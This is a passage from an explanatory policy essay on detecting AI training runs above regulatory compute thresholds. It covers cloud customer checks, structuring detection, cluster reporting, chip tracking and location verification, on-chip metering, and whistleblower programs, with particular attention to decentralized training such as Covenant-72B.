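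operations = chip-hours × 3,600 × operations per second

At the speed of the chips used to train Covenant-72B, 10^25 FLOP would take about 6 million chip-hours. A company could issue a warning when a customer reached, say, a tenth of that, without looking at any code.

Egan and Heim also see an advantage over export controls on chips, because a cloud company can cut off a customer's access at any time, while a government cannot take back a chip sold abroad.

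The scheme works best when one customer does most of the training. A Covenant-72B peer that rented eight chips for all 90 days of rounds would have used about 17,000 chip-hours, or 0.3 percent of the 6 million. Contributors who own their machines wouldn't appear in cloud records. Egan and Heim say cloud companies would have to cooperate with one another, and eventually across borders, to limit evasion.

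### Customer checks in American law

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. The rule would not have covered American customers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, lists it as proposed but not enacted, and no final version appears to have followed. The rule rested partly on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and partly on an older order about foreign cloud customers.

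A narrower duty took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centers that use advanced American chips now need a license to supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The requirement also applies if the customer's ultimate parent company is based there. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule should stop customers from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

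The limit is 12 million points of processing performance, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Data centers already above it have until 17 February 2027 to comply. American export rules calculate the points by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. A B200 performs about 2,500 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 40,000 points, so the limit equals about 300 of these chips.

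To comply, a data center has to find out who its large customers are and who owns them. This customer check serves only trade control. It doesn't count the FLOP used to train any model, and a customer from an unrestricted country can use any amount of compute. A typical Covenant-72B peer's server would have had 320,000 points, far below the limit, wherever its owner lived.

Nvidia is collecting similar information privately. Faisal, citing The Information, writes that Nvidia now requires neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to hand over customer lists before it allocates chips to them. If Nvidia applies this widely, it may soon know more than any government about who uses advanced chips.

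### Recognizing one run in many pieces

Banks have long dealt with customers who split one large payment into several small ones to stay below a reporting limit. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, study the same problem in computing. A developer could run parts of the training one after another, run them side by side, or disguise training as other work. Their method for detecting all three depends on five assumptions:

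1. Fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training.
2. These companies can record each job's hardware, duration, speed and network traffic without seeing the customer's code.
3. They know who their customers are.
4. They share information about large jobs with one another or with a central regulator, possibly under customer numbers instead of names.
5. Developers want a finished model within about 18 months. A method that forces them to take three years or more has therefore succeeded, because the model would be out of date.

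The test has two stages. The first sorts individual jobs by their total operations, their operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. A job that exceeds the limits on all three measures is classified as training, and a job that exceeds one or two is classified as potentially training. The limit for total operations is deliberately low because several jobs may be parts of the same training run. Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 operations when the legal threshold is 10^26.

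The second stage adds up a customer's suspicious jobs. It combines those that follow one another, and those that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data. An inspector looks at the customer if the sum exceeds the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough to reach it in less than three or four years. For a threshold of 10^26 and a period of three years, that speed is:

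10^26 ÷ 95 million seconds ≈ 10^18 operations per second

Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a training job doesn't help much, because a disguise can only add activity. A developer can make the job look busier or odder than it is, but can't remove the computation that training requires, so the job stays above the limits.

Seferis and Fist conclude that the test would catch every form of structuring they list, except that it would fail if the parts of a model could train with hardly any exchange of data. They recommend that governments watch research for signs of this, and they expect that checks built into the chips might then become necessary. They based their conclusion about the test on reasoning alone and didn't try it on real or simulated jobs.

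Later evidence supports some of Seferis and Fist's reasoning. They say that a run would still exchange a conspicuous amount of data after a 1,000-fold reduction. Covenant-72B reduced its traffic about 4,400-fold compared with ordinary training, yet each peer still downloaded roughly 32 gigabytes per round, or nearly 200 terabytes over the whole run. The exchanges also came at regular intervals, a pattern Seferis and Fist expect an inspector to look for.

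Another of the paper's reassurances is out of date. It points out that decentralized methods had worked only for models of up to about 1 billion parameters on four servers. Covenant-72B has more than 70 times as many parameters and was trained on an average of 17 servers. Nobody has trained a frontier model this way, but the gap between decentralized and frontier training is smaller than the paper implies.

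The fourth assumption is the weakest in practice, because no American or European law requires cloud companies to pool information about large jobs. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that getting companies to do so is mainly a political problem that would need international agreement, though they suggest the companies might do it voluntarily.

The test also groups jobs by customer. This works when a single developer uses several accounts and the companies have linked them to that developer. In a decentralized run the customers are different people, so a regulator would have to compare jobs across unrelated customers, and the published procedure doesn't explain how.

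Lower thresholds would make the screening more burdensome. If the first stage used the same ratio for the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it would flag jobs from 10^23 FLOP. At the rental price Cruz estimates for a Covenant-72B server, that much computing would cost about $380,000, which many ordinary companies can afford. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because very few customers can pay for frontier training. That assumption is fair at 10^26, where the first stage would start at about $3.8 million, but poor at 10^25.

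### A cluster in a single building

Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. To help find large runs through the hardware, it also required holders of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and capacity. The cluster rule covered machines in a single data center, connected by networking of more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 40,000 B200 chips.

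The table applies these conditions to several cases from earlier sections:

| | Single data center | Links above 100 gigabits per second | Peak operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's site in New Carlisle | Yes | Yes | About 7 × 10^20 |
| Each site in Epoch AI's 23-site example | Yes | Yes | More than 10^20 |
| Covenant-72B's network | No | No | About 5 × 10^17 |
| Hypothetical network of 5,000 such peers | No | No | 10^20 |

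The first two would have been reportable. A company that linked several giant sites would have had to report each one, so the definition still covered multi-site training at the frontier. Covenant-72B's network was too small to count under any definition.

In the last row, five thousand peers with one server each would have the same theoretical speed as a reportable cluster, but none would have had to file a cluster report, because the order applied to each data center separately. Although the developer would still have had to report a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, cluster reports were meant to give the government a second source, so that it didn't have to rely on the developer's word.

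The definition made sense when President Biden signed the order in October 2023. Training large models then required machines that exchanged gradients at every step, so the networking condition separated AI clusters from ordinary data centers. The following month, Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method for training language models with much less frequent communication between groups of machines.

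California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't require cluster reports and depend on what developers disclose. A new definition of a cluster could count all the chips one company controls, wherever they are. This would cover a developer that spread a training run across its own sites, but not a network of independent owners. A reporting threshold low enough to include each owner of an eight-chip server would also apply to many universities and small companies that aren't involved in frontier AI.

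In a May 2026 simulation, Rahman finds that a developer could exceed existing thresholds using clusters too small to require registration, though at considerable extra cost. Rahman recommends, among other measures, tracking chips and registering clusters by memory as well as speed.

### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking AI chips instead of searching for secret data centers. Distributed training allows many data centers to act as one, and a hidden site may be hard to find. Chips come from a short supply chain with few manufacturers. They propose locating the chips once, at the factory or through declarations and inspections, and then keeping track of them.

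A registry would record who owns each chip and where it is. Inspectors could check it with existing technology by counting the chips in a data center and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. They would need the owner's cooperation or a legal right of entry, and the checks become expensive when chips are spread among thousands of sites.

A chip's location doesn't show what it computes, so Scher and Thiergart add compute accounting. A data center logs what its chips did, and a verifier reruns a sample of the work. The data center then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited training run.

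Small amounts of unexplained compute add up across many sites. A data center with 1,000 B200 chips can perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days at Covenant-72B's speed. If its verified logs cover 80 percent of that, 8 × 10^23 FLOP is unexplained, well below the European systemic-risk threshold. Twenty such data centers would together have 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained, which exceeds the threshold. The regulator therefore needs more complete logs as the number of sites grows, or other evidence that the sites weren't working together.

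One proposed source of evidence for a regulator is a limit on the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of chips, for example 128, with fast links to one another but very slow links to the outside. The outside links would be fast enough to send text to users but too slow for training updates. They think existing technology would need only minor changes. Better compression of training updates makes this harder, because the limit has to be low enough to stop the compressed updates too.

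### Checking where a chip is

A remote location check uses a timed message instead of an inspector's visit. A server at a known place sends a signal, and the chip answers using a secret key that identifies it. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the answer comes back after 4 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 800 kilometers, so the chip is no more than 400 kilometers away. Congestion can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. Repeating the check from several servers narrows down the chip's location. The main security problem is protecting the key, since the check proves nothing if someone else has a copy.

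Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that location checks of this kind are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country a GPU is in, as export controls require, but not the building.

Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it will require neoclouds outside the United States to use its free tracking software, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The company gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News. The tool covers 100,000 GPUs, a small fraction of the world's AI chips.

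Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require security mechanisms on exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

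The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment, but its later decision to require tracking software makes his account easier to believe.

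The requirement has loosened. An August 2025 draft, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), required a mechanism "that permits location verification" before a chip could leave the country. The committee's 2026 version accepts other methods, such as on-site audits, and Newsroom America also lists company attestations. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't say they must be random or unannounced, so a company could prepare for them. The Commerce Department would have a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

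On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law, but it had not as of 5 December.

The act would help enforce a compute threshold only indirectly. It applies to exported chips, so it would not cover contributors in the United States. Every chip in a decentralized run could also be where its owner said it was. A regulator could use a global registry built on location checks to learn how many chips are in a country and who holds them. That would set an upper limit on undeclared training there, but the regulator would still need to know how the owners used the chips.

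### Counting operations on the chip

A meter inside the chip would measure the quantity the law refers to. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations, memory use and network traffic. However, they are meant to help engineers find faults, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes them as the weakest option against someone who wants to falsify the count.

A more ambitious design adds small security circuits that each track a usage allowance, which falls as the chip works. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and a chip could have 10,000 of them:

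40,000 × 10,000 = 400 million transistors

That is 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Another design puts a separate processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors everything that goes in and out.

None of these exists as a working product. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, then 4 more years before enough chips have the meters. If work started now, enough chips would have them between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Even on the slower of the earlier extrapolations, decentralized runs would reach 10^26 FLOP in 2029. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the separate processor. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips, without waiting for owners to replace their hardware.

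Electricity use is easier to measure but is a much less precise sign of AI training. Training BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter open model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly as much as 120 households. Utilities already meter electricity, but climate simulations and other scientific computing can look similar, and nobody has published an error rate for recognizing AI training from power use. Power data works well for finding very large sites but poorly for finding networks of small servers.

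### People who know about the run

A run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 2,500 chips and $38 million in rent. Engineers would know the size of the model, accountants would pay the bills, and suppliers would deliver the servers. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective partly because they can help verify many kinds of claims, such as those about AI models, development practices and AI chip production. An interview can also reveal whether a developer split up a run on purpose, which a regulator can only infer from usage records.

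American law is moving towards rewarding informants, though so far only for reporting export violations. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who give BIS credible information about chip smuggling, but the House still had to pass it (Senator Warner's office, 2026). SB 53 protects only employees and offers no rewards.

Legislators could extend both ideas to false or missing compute reports. Contributors would be useful witnesses because there are many of them and most have no particular loyalty to the coordinator. But a contributor may know only its own workload and roughly how many peers it has. The coordinator's staff know the planned N and D, so a reward that reached them would be more useful.

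Officials can join a permissionless network as contributors and see the current weights and how often the peers synchronize, without needing a witness. A server like those used for Covenant-72B costs about $1,200 a day.

### Whether governing general-purpose computing is realistic

Mueller's objection is that AI compute is just distributed computing, so governing it would require unrealistic control over all computing infrastructure. More than half of the Pluralis-8B contributors' machines, for example, had gaming cards, which a registry of AI chips would miss unless it also covered consumer gaming hardware.

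Regulators arguably don't need to watch all computers, because large training runs need a great many specialized chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest excluding chips that are unsuitable for AI, as American export controls already do, and sites too small to matter. They concede that distributed training makes the second exclusion difficult, since groups of a few thousand chips could combine, and that governments might have to monitor fairly small data centers.

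Which side is right depends on the threshold, as with Heim and Pilz's argument. Governments can track the chip purchases behind a frontier run without monitoring anyone's home. But reaching the first European threshold, 10^23 FLOP, takes only about 25 B200 chips running for 100 days. Finding every group of that size would require something close to the control Mueller describes, and the loss of privacy would be out of proportion to the danger of such small models.

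A mid-sized company could obtain enough specialized chips to reach the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, but a volunteer network would need thousands of contributors and could hardly recruit them in secret. The realistic worry is therefore a developer who owns or rents specialized chips and hides how they work together. Customer checks, shared cloud records and a chip registry would all address that case without controls on ordinary computers. Most of these measures still lack a legal basis, and those that Congress is about to adopt are meant to find smuggled chips.
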